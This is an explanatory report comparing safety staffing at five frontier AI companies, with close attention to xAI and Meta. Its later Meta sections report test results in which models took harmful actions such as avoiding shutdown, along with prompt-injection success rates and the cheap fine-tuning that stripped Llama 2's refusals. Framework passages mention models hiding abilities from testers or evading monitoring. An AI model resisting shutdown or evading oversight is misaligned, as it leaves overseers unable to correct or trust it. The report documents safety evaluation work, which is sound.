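# Safety staffing at xAI and Meta compared with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

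## The five companies and the jobs being compared

AI safety staffing refers to the people AI companies employ to keep their models from causing harm, including how many there are, what they work on and what share of the workforce they make up. The subject mainly concerns frontier developers, which are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Comparisons usually cover five of them, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all American or American-owned. Most do not publish how many safety staff they have.

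xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, and Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Critics accuse both of running safety with far fewer people than the other three. Some go further and argue that xAI and Meta lowered the baseline, the industry's usual level of safety investment. That can mean the least any company gets away with, the average, or the practice of the leaders, and the charge is most serious if the leaders cut back.

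The accusation raises the questions of how large the staffing gap is and whether it changed what other companies do. Answering the first would not answer the second, because a company can neglect safety without affecting its rivals, and a rival can shrink its safety teams for reasons unrelated to xAI or Meta.

### The companies

Google DeepMind has the longest history of the five. DeepMind began in London in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and in 2023 Google merged it with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain. The combined unit trains the Gemini models and is wholly owned by Google, whose parent company is Alphabet. Woo's *Google DeepMind* (2025), a staff chart for the technology news site The Information, put the unit at about 5,600 employees in September 2025, up from 2,500 two years earlier. Some of that growth came from Google moving the Gemini chatbot and several research teams into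 the unit, according to Woo's *Google DeepMind's Expanding Org*. Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, gives a much lower estimate of about 4,013 people in March 2026 in *How many employees work at DeepMind?* (2026). Its figure is for DeepMind Technologies Ltd., the London company, so it may miss people whom Google employs directly. The two totals differ by almost 1,600 people, so any count of the unit's much smaller safety teams may also be unreliable.

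Meta opened an AI research laboratory, Facebook AI Research, in 2013, two years before OpenAI was founded. For a decade its researchers published widely on computer vision, translation and language. Meta joined the commercial race in generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) in February 2023, when it set up a product group and released the first of its Llama models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) outsiders could obtain and run themselves. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, controls Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. The company had about 79,000 employees at the end of 2025, but most worked on its social networks, advertising business and other products, so the total is a poor guide to the size of its AI effort.

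A group that included Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. It makes the GPT models and ChatGPT, whose release in late 2022 started the current AI race. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the board of the company that now operates the business. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Altman is still chief executive, but his co-founder Greg Brockman runs the company day to day, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI* in August, drawing on reporting by The Verge.

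OpenAI's total staff has grown about twelvefold in three years. It had 375 employees in February 2023 and 770 late that year, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*, a newsletter from The Information. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach about 8,000 during the year, with most of the new hires in product development, engineering, research and sales. A staff chart at The Information still showed roughly 4,500 in July. Unless hiring had stalled, that number was probably out of date, and the total in December 2026 is likely to be well above it.

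Former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. It makes the Claude models. Pasricha counted 85 employees at the start of 2023 and 300 near the end of that year. Anthropic had roughly 940 by the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the figures from the company's registration for a public share offering.

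Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges directors to weigh a stated public purpose against the interests of shareholders. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. On most other shareholder matters, the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders will largely run the company for as long as they stay, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. He also thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

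xAI is the one true newcomer. Musk publicly disowned OpenAI in February 2023 and launched xAI in July as an alternative to it, with engineers from Microsoft, Google and other rivals, as Beltran (2025), in *The top power players at Elon Musk’s OpenAI competitor, xAI*, recounted for Fortune. Its models carry the name Grok. An early picture of the staff comes from Beltran (2023), in *xAI org chart*, which named twelve technical employees four months after the launch, seven of whom had worked at Google or DeepMind. The one name on the list from an AI safety organisation was Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, who advised the company from outside. Beltran had to piece the list together from public traces, so it was surely incomplete.

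Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, absorbed xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026) shows that Musk holds enough Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, to elect a majority of the board. Before the share sale he had 85.1% of all votes, according to *SpaceX公布招股书，目标估值高达2万亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. The same article reports that SpaceX had more than 22,000 full-time employees on 31 March 2026. That total includes people who build rockets and satellites, so it is only an upper limit for xAI, whose own size is uncertain.

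Musk and Zuckerberg can each set the size of a safety team without winning a vote. OpenAI and Anthropic have bodies with a public mission that could in principle object to cuts. Google DeepMind has no such separate body above it, yet critics usually group it with OpenAI and Anthropic. How a company is controlled therefore cannot fully explain how much it spends on safety.

The companies are also linked by hiring and contracts. Many of OpenAI's technical staff came from Google, DeepMind and Meta, according to The Information. People who change employers take habits and expectations with them, which is one way a low or high standard of safety work could spread. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX, which now owns xAI, $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, Huxiu reported.

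### What counts as safety work

Safety staff are people whose main job is to make AI models safe. Companies and journalists use the word "safety" for at least six kinds of work, some of which fit that definition better than others.

Technical safety research aims to keep AI models under human control and pursuing their intended goals, and to test them for dangerous abilities. Much of it is called alignment research. For example, a researcher might train a model to pursue a hidden goal and then see whether colleagues can discover it. People worried about losing control of AI usually mean this kind of work when they ask how many safety staff a company has.

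A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause serious harm, such as by building weapons or attacking computer systems. This work belongs to the same field, but the people who do it work to a release schedule, and some companies give them their own team. For example, a tester might set up a small network of computers with known security holes, tell a new model to break in, and record how far it gets without human help.

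Product safety is work on the released product. For example, an engineer might collect the prompts that users have found to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent, and train a filter to catch them. The methods overlap with those of technical safety research, and one person may do both in the same month. But product safety engineers want today's chatbot to follow its rules, while many alignment researchers study problems they expect to become serious in later, more capable models.

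Content moderation deals with what users post or make. For example, a moderator reviews a reported image and, if it breaks the rules, removes it or suspends the account. Meta's staff numbers are especially easy to misread because it moderated its social networks on an enormous scale long before generative AI. A moderator who handles disputes between Facebook users does a kind of safety work, but that work does not make an AI model safer.

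Security staff protect a company's systems from theft and intrusion. Their work matters to AI safety mainly because anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the company's filters. A security engineer might cut the number of employees who can copy the weights from several hundred to a dozen. The same engineer may spend the rest of the week securing office laptops and the payroll system.

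Policy staff write rules and deal with governments. One might draft instructions for how a chatbot should answer a user who mentions suicide, and another might lobby against a safety bill. A generous count of safety staff would include both.

OpenAI advertises these kinds of work side by side. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), which is built from copies of the company's public job board, showed 749 openings in 33 teams on 21 August 2026. The ten oldest included posts for a researcher in alignment, a researcher in "Robustness & Safety Training", a software engineer in "Integrity Foundations" and an engineer in application security. A count of safety jobs could include all four or only the first. The advertisement for robustness and safety training had been up for 3.2 years. FirstIn attributes such cases to a high hiring bar, poor pay or a lack of takers, but a company may also leave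 one advertisement up and hire many people through it. Open posts are therefore weak evidence of how many safety staff a company has or wants.

Outsiders mostly see safety work through two kinds of document. A safety framework is a company's published rules for which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a danger threshold. A system card, also called a model card, is published with a model and reports how the company tested it and what it found. Both take people to produce, so a missing or very thin system card may indicate a small safety staff, but a well-staffed company may also keep its results private.

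### How the same company can report 20 or 500

Suppose that a company employs 500 people in the six kinds of work, in the proportions below. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of work | People | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical safety research | 20 | 20 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | 15 | 35 |
| Product safety | 90 | 125 |
| Security | 100 | 225 |
| Policy | 25 | 250 |
| Content moderation | 250 | 500 |

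A company could truthfully report 20 alignment researchers or 500 people working on safety, depending on the question. Comparing the first figure from one company with the second from another would show a gap of 25 to 1, even if the two companies had identical staffing. Contractors widen the range further, because companies often hire outside firms for moderation, and those firms' workers aren't included in employee totals.

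Part-time work causes similar confusion. The usual remedy is to count full-time equivalents (FTE), where 1 FTE equals one person working full time. If 40 engineers each spend one day of a five-day week on safety, they add up to 8 FTE. The company could also say that 40 people work on safety, or that nobody does so as their main job.

The percentage of employees who work on safety depends on the size of the whole company. Twenty safety researchers would have been about 7% of Anthropic in late 2023, when it had 300 employees, and would be about 0.4% of the 5,300 it had in September 2026. At Meta the same 20 would be 0.03% of the workforce, but that figure is almost meaningless because most of its employees have nothing to do with training AI models. Whole-company totals for Meta and SpaceX are best left out of these calculations. For OpenAI and Anthropic, where nearly everyone works on AI or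 on selling it, a percentage is informative as long as the safety and total headcounts come from about the same date.

Even a careful headcount covers only part of what a company invests. Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel and $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. Safety researchers need computing power for their experiments as much as their colleagues do, so 20 people with plenty of it may get more done than 60 who have to wait for it.

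## How many safety staff each company is known to have

xAI is the only one of the five companies that has reported how many safety staff it has in the main public survey of AI developers, declaring four people in 2025. An outside estimate puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200. Anthropic and Google DeepMind are counted only in a combined total for several companies, and neither the survey nor the estimate gives a number for Meta.

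### The Future of Life Institute's survey

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technology, grades AI companies on safety about twice a year. It sends them a questionnaire to fill gaps in the public record and publishes their answers. In one item, it asks for the name, mission and approximate number of full-time-equivalent technical staff (researchers and research engineers) of any team "focused primarily on technical AI safety research". It also asks companies to say whether each team works on immediate product safety or longer-term research, and to count each person once, under their main team.

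A full count of safety staff would include people working on technical safety research, dangerous-capability evaluation and the more technical side of product safety. It would leave out policy staff and content moderators. It would also miss an engineer who spends one day a week on safety, because their main team does something else.

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) included answers about safety staffing from three companies: xAI, OpenAI and Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai. xAI listed three full-time-equivalent staff in a team called "AI Safety Engineer" and one in a team called "Product Safety". OpenAI said it had multiple teams working on safety, alignment, evaluations, trustworthiness and governance, but did not give their names or sizes. Zhipu said this information was confidential.

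xAI probably had fewer than four people on technical safety research. xAI said its three safety engineers did forward-looking research and also improved the released models, for example by building filters and blocking jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). If they split their time evenly, xAI had one and a half full-time equivalents on research. The answer is also from before the release of Grok 4 in July 2025.

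Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the respondents for the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in December 2025. Anthropic said it began as a safety research laboratory and named four areas of work, "and more", but gave no staff number. OpenAI named the two people in charge and listed seven "subteams and projects", including mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour, and "anti-scheming", which tries to stop models from secretly pursuing their own goals. Because the list mixes teams with projects, it doesn't even show how many teams OpenAI had. xAI and Google DeepMind returned the survey but appear to have left the staffing question blank.

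xAI had stopped taking part by the time the Future of Life Institute published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. Meta, absent from both 2025 editions, named a "Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" and an "AI Security Team". Red teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. Meta gave no headcount and referred readers to the safety report for its Muse Spark model. Google DeepMind appears to have skipped the question again.

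| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | 3 on AI safety, 1 on product safety | Apparently blank | Did not take part |
| Meta | No answers | No answers | Teams named, no number |
| OpenAI | Areas of work, no number | Seven sub-teams and projects, no number | Eight sub-teams and projects, no number |
| Anthropic | No answers | Four areas of work, no number | The same four areas, no number |
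| Google DeepMind | No answers | Apparently blank | Apparently blank |
| Z.ai, for comparison | Confidential | 20 to 30 | More than 10 |

Z.ai's figures show why such answers need careful reading. Its safety staff seem to have halved in about seven months, but the drop may have come entirely from counting fewer teams. In December Z.ai named three teams, covering evaluation, safety and post-training, the stage that shapes how a finished model behaves. In July it named only a "Safety Center", whose work it described as product safety, so the later figure may include no technical safety research.

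An empty cell in the table doesn't necessarily mean a small safety team. A company may withhold the number because its team is tiny, but a large company may also not want rivals to know how it divides its researchers. Google DeepMind and xAI both have empty cells, and only other evidence, such as published research and system cards, distinguishes them.

The Future of Life Institute has had to judge safety staffing without totals. In July 2025 it advised OpenAI to rebuild lost safety team capacity, although it had no headcount from before or after the loss. A year later it reported "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI and told the company to build a substantial one. It based this judgement on public evidence up to 3 June 2026, and xAI had submitted nothing that might have corrected it.

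### Olson's estimate

Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Bloomberg, 18 March) that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. She based this on a count made from outside the companies, which she called "a rough estimate".

Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short digest of Olson's column, reports that she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of the more than 11,000 people those companies employed. It puts xAI at two or three people and OpenAI at about 200, but does not make clear whether Olson counted them herself or took the figures from earlier reports. It also notes that the column does not define "safety" roles or disclose how they were counted.

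Other employee counts suggest that Olson's 373 people were probably closer to 3% of the workforce than to 3.4%. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees at the time, and Google DeepMind had between 4,000 and 5,600. Anthropic would have had about 3,200 in March if it grew steadily between its known totals for the end of 2024 and September 2026. That puts the total for the three companies between 11,700 and 13,300, without counting xAI. The difference between the two percentages is small compared with the uncertainty about who belongs in the 373.

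If the two figures for single companies are part of Olson's total, subtracting them leaves about 170 people for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. The table uses the headcounts above. xAI's total headcount in March 2026 is uncertain, so its row assumes 1,000 employees for illustration.

| Company | Safety staff | All employees | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | About 200 | About 4,500 | 4.4% |
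| Anthropic and Google DeepMind together | About 170 | 7,200 to 8,800 | 1.9% to 2.4% |
| xAI | 2 or 3 | 1,000 (assumed) | 0.2% to 0.3% |
| Meta | Not counted | Not comparable | None |

These shares put OpenAI at about twice the level of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a surprising result since Anthropic presents itself as the company most devoted to safety. The difference may be real, but it is at least as likely that safety staff were counted more broadly at OpenAI, for example by including product safety engineers there but only research teams at the other two. The figures therefore can't be used to rank the three companies.

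These figures do support a large gap between OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI had 67 to 100 times as many safety staff, and its total workforce can't have been nearly that many times larger than xAI's. The gap shrinks with a narrower definition of safety staff. If only 40 of OpenAI's 200 did technical safety research and the other 160 worked on product safety, OpenAI's share would fall from 4.4% to 0.9% of its workforce. If all three of xAI's safety staff did research, OpenAI would have about 13 times as many researchers. Relative to total workforce, its lead would be about 3 to 1 if xAI had 1,000 employees and 9 to 1 if it had 3,000.

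A broader definition of safety staff would raise OpenAI's share. Adding 100 security engineers and 50 policy staff to its 200 would bring it to 7.8%. These splits are invented, but all are consistent with Mentat's summary, so the share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 8%. xAI presumably has security and policy staff too, and a fair comparison would then have to include them, but there is no public count of either.

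### How the workforce total distorts the share

OpenAI planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. If it reached that number and still had 200 safety staff, they would make up 2.5% of its workforce. It would need about 155 more safety staff to keep the share at 4.4%.

A lower percentage of safety staff does not necessarily mean less safety work per model, because many new employees work in sales. The research group Epoch AI analysed job openings at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and found that sales and related jobs rose within a year from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Much of the increase was in technical jobs helping business customers use AI. The share of openings for all other jobs, including safety, therefore fell at both companies.

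Dividing by the number of people who train and study models would avoid this distortion, but outsiders seldom know that number. The distortion matters less for xAI's low figure than for the others, because a safety team of three people is small however many salespeople the company hires.

Job openings also show only the roles a company wants to fill, so a firm that filled its safety teams last year could have no safety openings this year, while one whose safety researchers keep leaving would have many.

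### Publications and estimates of the whole field

Another way to work around the missing headcounts is to look at what the companies publish. An analysis from January 2026 covered 59 OpenAI blog posts published since 2016, 86 Anthropic posts published since 2021 and 233 Google DeepMind papers from an index that starts in 2023. One of Google's Gemini models estimated from each title how likely the work was to concern safety, capabilities or something else. The analysis then used these estimates to class each work as safety or not, and fitted a curve to show how the safety share changed over time.

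OpenAI did better than its reputation suggests, and its share was improving. Google DeepMind differed from the other two, but the analysis includes a recommendation to discount this difference. The DeepMind share is probably the closest of the three to how researchers spend their time, because an index of papers includes most of what a company's researchers write, whereas a company chooses carefully what goes on the front page of its website.

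The samples are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so relabeling one title would change a single year's share by about 17 percentage points. The equivalent is about 6 points for Anthropic and a little over 1 for Google DeepMind. Smoothing the curve over several years reduces these jumps but can't add information. A title is weak evidence of what a paper is about, since work on making a model follow instructions could count as safety or as capability.

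The share of a company's papers that are about safety is a poor guide to the size of its safety staff, because companies are more secretive about other research. They keep much of their work on better models private because rivals could copy it, but they have good reason to publish safety research, which earns goodwill and gives competitors less of an advantage. If a company had 50 safety researchers who published 20 papers and 950 other researchers who also published 20, safety would make up half of its publications but only 5% of its researchers. A high share of safety publications does show that a company has a working safety group and lets it publish.

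xAI and Meta are missing from this analysis, which covered only companies with a convenient collection of publications and treated the rest as less important. For the comparison between them and the other three, it offers nothing.

Estimates of the size of the whole AI safety field require a headcount for each company, but they can't independently confirm what publications suggest about staffing, because they rely on publications too. One estimator used a company's research agenda and published output to estimate its number of full-time-equivalent employees, counting only teams that worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability. The estimator accepted that the results for Google DeepMind and Anthropic could be too low, because both had grown quickly and many other employees might work on safety some of the time.

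It was also unclear whom to count in a 2025 estimate of the size of the AI safety field. For organisations outside technical research, its author guessed what fraction of staff worked on AI safety and conceded that some guesses were probably too high. A reader objected that the list of organisations included Google DeepMind but left out Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which also had safety or governance teams, though xAI's was smaller. The author agreed to add more of the companies.

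### Whether dedicated staff are the right thing to count

These counts all assume that safety is the work of particular people, which some critics of the comparison dispute. One writer in the newsletter Hyperdimensional argued that the only coherent way to make a complex system safe is for safety to be "deeply integrated across every function" of AI development. The writer pointed to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when managers ignored concerns that people had raised. On this view, a separate safety department can make things worse because everyone else comes to see safety as that department's job.

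The people who choose a model's training data and rewards can prevent faults that a separate safety team would only find afterwards. A count of dedicated safety staff leaves out this work. If 2,000 engineers each spent 5% of their time on safety, together they would spend twice as much time on it as a rival's 50 full-time safety researchers, but the rival would look far better in the count.

A reader replied to the writer that the Challenger disaster shows the danger of ignoring a safety team but gives no reason to think that having no team would be safer. The writer agreed that companies should employ safety staff and denied having argued otherwise. OpenAI had closed a safety group, and the reader doubted that it did so to spread safety through the company. The two agreed more on the principle than on whether companies that cite it are sincere.

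In July 2026 OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Heidecke was one of the two leaders OpenAI had named in that month's edition of the institute's survey. A merger like this may bring safety researchers closer to the people who train the models, but it may also leave them with a manager whose main task is to produce better models quickly. A headcount wouldn't show either effect, and one based on team names might fall even if every researcher kept the same job.

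The strongest argument for dedicated safety staff is that someone then has to answer for the work. Safety work that takes up five per cent of an engineer's week is easy to drop in the month before a release, and no manager would notice if 2,000 people each dropped it. A safety team has a budget, a leader and a task that outsiders can ask about. It can also disagree with the people who built the model, who would find it awkward to challenge their own work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should run like nuclear plants. The comparison partly supports both sides, because nuclear plants expect every operator to take responsibility for safety but also keep separate staff to check the operators' work and admit outside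 inspectors.

Having only three or four dedicated safety staff is a worse sign for dangerous-capability evaluation and long-term alignment research than for the everyday behaviour of a chatbot. Product engineers can do much of the work on everyday behaviour fairly well, because the people who build a chatbot can also train it to refuse harmful requests, and users soon complain if it fails. Dangerous-capability evaluation is harder to share with them, because testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes expertise that most engineers lack, and the result may delay their own release. Alignment research is harder still to share, because it helps no current product and a busy product team would always have something more urgent to do.

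A company that spreads safety work across its teams should still have evidence of that work, such as thorough system cards and clear rules about who can stop a release. xAI's record gives little support to the idea that it works this way. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found large gaps in xAI's dangerous-capability evaluations, including no data on whether its models could carry out AI research. It also found that xAI had no procedure connecting a crossed danger threshold to the decision to release a model.

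## Meta: safety work moved between groups

In January 2024, Mark Zuckerberg told a US Senate committee that Meta had around 40,000 people working on safety and security. Meta has not published a comparable figure for people working on the safety of its AI models. Outsiders can't easily estimate the number because Meta has moved this work between groups several times since 2023.

### Moderators and security staff

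Most of the 40,000 did not work on AI models, and many were not Meta employees. Meta had about 67,000 employees at the end of 2023, so the total only makes sense if it includes workers at the outside firms that review posts for Meta.

Some of these people do help with AI models. An investigator who has spent years tracking election fraud on Facebook can guess what a fraudster would ask a chatbot to do, and Meta has had such specialists attack its models before release. That experience is valuable for product safety but much less useful for technical safety research, because reviewing Facebook posts doesn't teach people how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities from testers.

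Former employees are often a good source on team size, but those who left Meta have reason to be careful. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute criticised the company for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars people from criticising a former employer. Meta gave the institute the names of two safety teams but no staff number.

### Who was responsible for model safety

Before 2023, Meta's AI research lab, FAIR, built language models mainly as research. A separate Responsible AI team worked on how AI affected users, and much of this work was on bias in the systems that rank posts and target adverts. The team's members came from civil rights, policy, engineering and AI research, according to CoinGeek's *Meta shuts down its Responsible AI team following internal restructuring*.

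In February 2023, Meta set up a product group for generative AI, which soon took over the Llama models. For most of that year, this group and the separate Responsible AI team were therefore both responsible for safety. Engineers in the new group trained the models to refuse harmful requests.

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in mid-November 2023 and moved the members into its generative AI and infrastructure groups, CoinGeek reported. Less than a month earlier, Meta had described its model evaluations and red teaming to the British government in a document summarised in AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Meta)* (2023).

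The breakup removed a team with its own leader, and afterwards nobody outside Meta could tell whether a former member still worked on safety or had become an ordinary product engineer. The number of safety staff may not have changed on the day of the breakup, and Meta could make the usual case for spreading safety work across a company.

Ownership changed again in 2025. Joelle Pineau, the head of the research division, announced her departure in April, according to Associated Press' *Meta AI research division boss, face of company’s ‘open-source’ approach* (2025). In June Zuckerberg put the company's AI work under a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI. Summer Yue, Scale AI's head of research, followed Wang to Meta in July to work on alignment and safety, according to TBPN's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent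 surge* (2025).

| Period | Group that built the main models | Where safety staff worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2023 | FAIR | FAIR and the Responsible AI team |
| February to November 2023 | Generative AI group | That group and the Responsible AI team |
| November 2023 to mid-2025 | Generative AI group | Mostly the same group, some in infrastructure |
| Since mid-2025 | Meta Superintelligence Labs | Two named teams inside the labs by April 2026 |

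Meta also has staff who write rules for its chatbots, but having more of them would not necessarily have made the rules safer. In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal guidelines that had allowed the chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Legal, policy and engineering staff had all approved the guidelines. Meta removed the passages after the reporter asked about them. The report came out while Meta was reorganising its AI groups again, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* covered the two stories together.

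In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs at Superintelligence Labs, leaving just under 3,000. The cuts affected FAIR, product teams and infrastructure, but not TBD Lab, the group around Wang that trains Meta's leading models. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision.

Meta did not say how many of the 600 worked on safety. If the cuts had fallen evenly, safety teams would have lost about one person in six. They could have lost almost no one if they worked closely with TBD Lab, or far more if most of their members were FAIR researchers. Losses at FAIR would matter most for technical safety research, because a research lab can spend years on a problem that no current product has.

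Meta also cut jobs that week in the organisation that reviews new products for privacy and legal risks, after automating part of the work. Few of those reviewers would count as safety staff for AI models.

By June 2026 Meta had also built an Applied AI unit of 6,500 people. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) described engineers angry that Meta had drafted them to label data, and reported that the chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious". Labelled examples are one way to teach a model which requests to refuse, so some of these engineers may have been doing product safety work without anyone calling it that.

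### The Llama papers and Purple Llama

Meta's publications are better evidence of its safety work than its organisation charts. The Llama 2 paper of July 2023 reported that more than 350 people had tried to make the model misbehave, including employees, contractors and specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. For the smallest version of the model, the number of harmful answers one person could draw out per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of attack and retraining.

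Those 350 people were not equivalent to 350 full-time safety staff. If each had spent one week on the exercise, their work would have totaled about 7 full-time equivalents over a year. Still, the paper shows that Meta could find many testers and had engineers who could use the results for further training.

The July 2024 Llama 3 paper included dangerous-capability evaluations with human volunteers. In one, 62 employees, half of them experienced in offensive security, tried one hacking challenge with only the internet and then another with both the internet and the model. In a second experiment, pairs of people spent six hours writing fictitious plans for a chemical or biological attack, some with the model and some without. Neither experiment showed a significant benefit from using the model.

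Trials like these take far more staff time than an automated benchmark, because staff have to design the tasks, recruit volunteers and find experts to mark the results. They suggest that the generative AI group still had substantial capacity for evaluation after the Responsible AI team disappeared. But the paper listed several hundred contributors without their jobs, so readers could not count the evaluators. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it published a model card but no comparable paper.

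Meta launched Purple Llama, a set of free safety tools for developers, in December 2023, about three weeks after it broke up its Responsible AI team. One tool, Llama Guard, is a separate model that flags user requests and chatbot answers that break the rules. Another, CyberSecEval, tests how often a model writes insecure code or agrees to help with a cyberattack. Meta released several later versions of both, which suggests it had a standing group of engineers working mostly on product safety and cybersecurity evaluation.

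### How open weights change the job

Meta needed such tools partly because it released the Llama weights. A company that keeps its weights private can train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and suspend accounts that keep asking for dangerous help. If someone gets around these safeguards, the company can usually fix the problem for every user within days.

Meta gives up most of this control when it releases the weights. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the filters, and Meta has no account to suspend. The model keeps its trained refusals at first, but further training can remove them. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did this to the largest Llama 2 chat model with one graphics processor and a budget under $200, and the model then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests. Meta could not reverse the change in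 anyone's copy, and withdrawing the download would not have deleted existing copies.

Safety work on an open model therefore has to happen mostly before release, and it has to test what the model could do after someone removes its safeguards. Testing the finished chatbot with its safeguards in place isn't enough to measure this. One method is to deliberately train a copy to do a dangerous task well, then measure how well it performs.

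OpenAI follows the same logic. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had fine-tuned its open-weight model, gpt-oss, for biological and cyber tasks to estimate the worst case, but had not done so for GPT-5.5, whose weights it has not released. It instead tested versions of GPT-5.5 that had no refusal training.

Releasing models openly can make a company's safety staff look smaller even when the company is not neglecting safety. Developers who build on Llama take over much of the product safety work for their own services, and their staff are not counted in Meta's headcount. University researchers who cannot see inside closed models have also done a great deal of safety research on Llama. But neither group can stop a dangerous model once it is released, so Meta's few months of testing before release matter more than they would at a company with closed models. Meta also needs product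 safety staff after release, because its own assistant, Meta AI, has a huge number of users.

### The 2025 framework and its successor

In February 2025 Meta published its first safety framework, the Frontier AI Framework, which covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. It started from the catastrophes Meta wanted to prevent. Meta would stop developing a model if its risk was "critical", meaning it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the attacks the framework listed. If the risk was "high", meaning the model would help significantly but not make the attack possible by itself, Meta would not release it until safeguards had lowered the risk.

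The framework relied more on expert judgement than on fixed test scores, and senior managers reviewed the result. That process could work with many evaluators or only a few, so the framework is weak evidence about staffing. Meta did accept in the document that it might have to withhold a model, a notable commitment for the leading advocate of open weights.

Meta replaced it in 2026 with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which adds loss of control as a third area. Evaluators now have to ask whether a model could hide its abilities from them, evade monitoring, or speed up AI development faster than people can assess the results. These evaluations are closer to technical safety research than the old tests were, and need staff with different skills. Meta also said it would publish reports on its evaluation results, its reasons for releasing each model and the weaknesses it had yet to fix.

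The Future of Life Institute was more critical. It credited Meta with giving more detail on how it identifies risks, but asked for measurable thresholds and a way to audit the framework. It also listed Meta as one of four companies that had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Meta told the institute that it had put most of the new framework into practice.

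### The Muse Spark report

Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Superintelligence Labs, on 8 April 2026. Unlike with Llama, Meta kept the model's weights private, though Zuckerberg promised to release open models later, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is 157 pages long and dated 28 April, 20 days after the release. Its listed authors are the two teams that Meta named to the Future of Life Institute, with Yue as the contact, so it is easier to tell which part of the company did this work than it was for the safety work on Llama. There is still no way to count the people in either team.

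Meta's evaluators rated Muse Spark "high risk" for chemical and biological attacks because they could not rule out that, without safeguards, it would materially help someone carry one out. After Meta added safeguards, they judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower". On one test of dangerous biology requests, Meta's system refused 98.0%, compared with 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 59.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison probably overstates Meta's lead, because Meta tested its own finished product but reached its rivals' models through APIs that lack some of the protections in their apps.

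Results were worse when Muse Spark worked as an agent, a model that acts on a user's behalf with tools such as email and a browser. In one test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, attacks succeeded 11.7% of the time against Muse Spark and between 0.2% and 3.0% of the time against the three rivals. In a test of whether a model would take harmful actions, for example to avoid being shut down, Muse Spark did so in 47.7% of cases, Gemini in 51.4% and the other two in none. Meta treated its agent tests as a baseline for later products, because most of the tests assumed access to tools that Meta AI did not yet have.

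Meta's safety work on Muse Spark probably took more people than the four safety staff xAI declared in 2025. The testers needed knowledge of biology, chemistry, hacking and deceptive behaviour in models, and they prepared a version of Muse Spark without refusal training so that refusals would not hide its abilities. Meta probably has permanent staff for this work, since it went on to publish two more long reports, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, on a version that reasons for longer, and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*.

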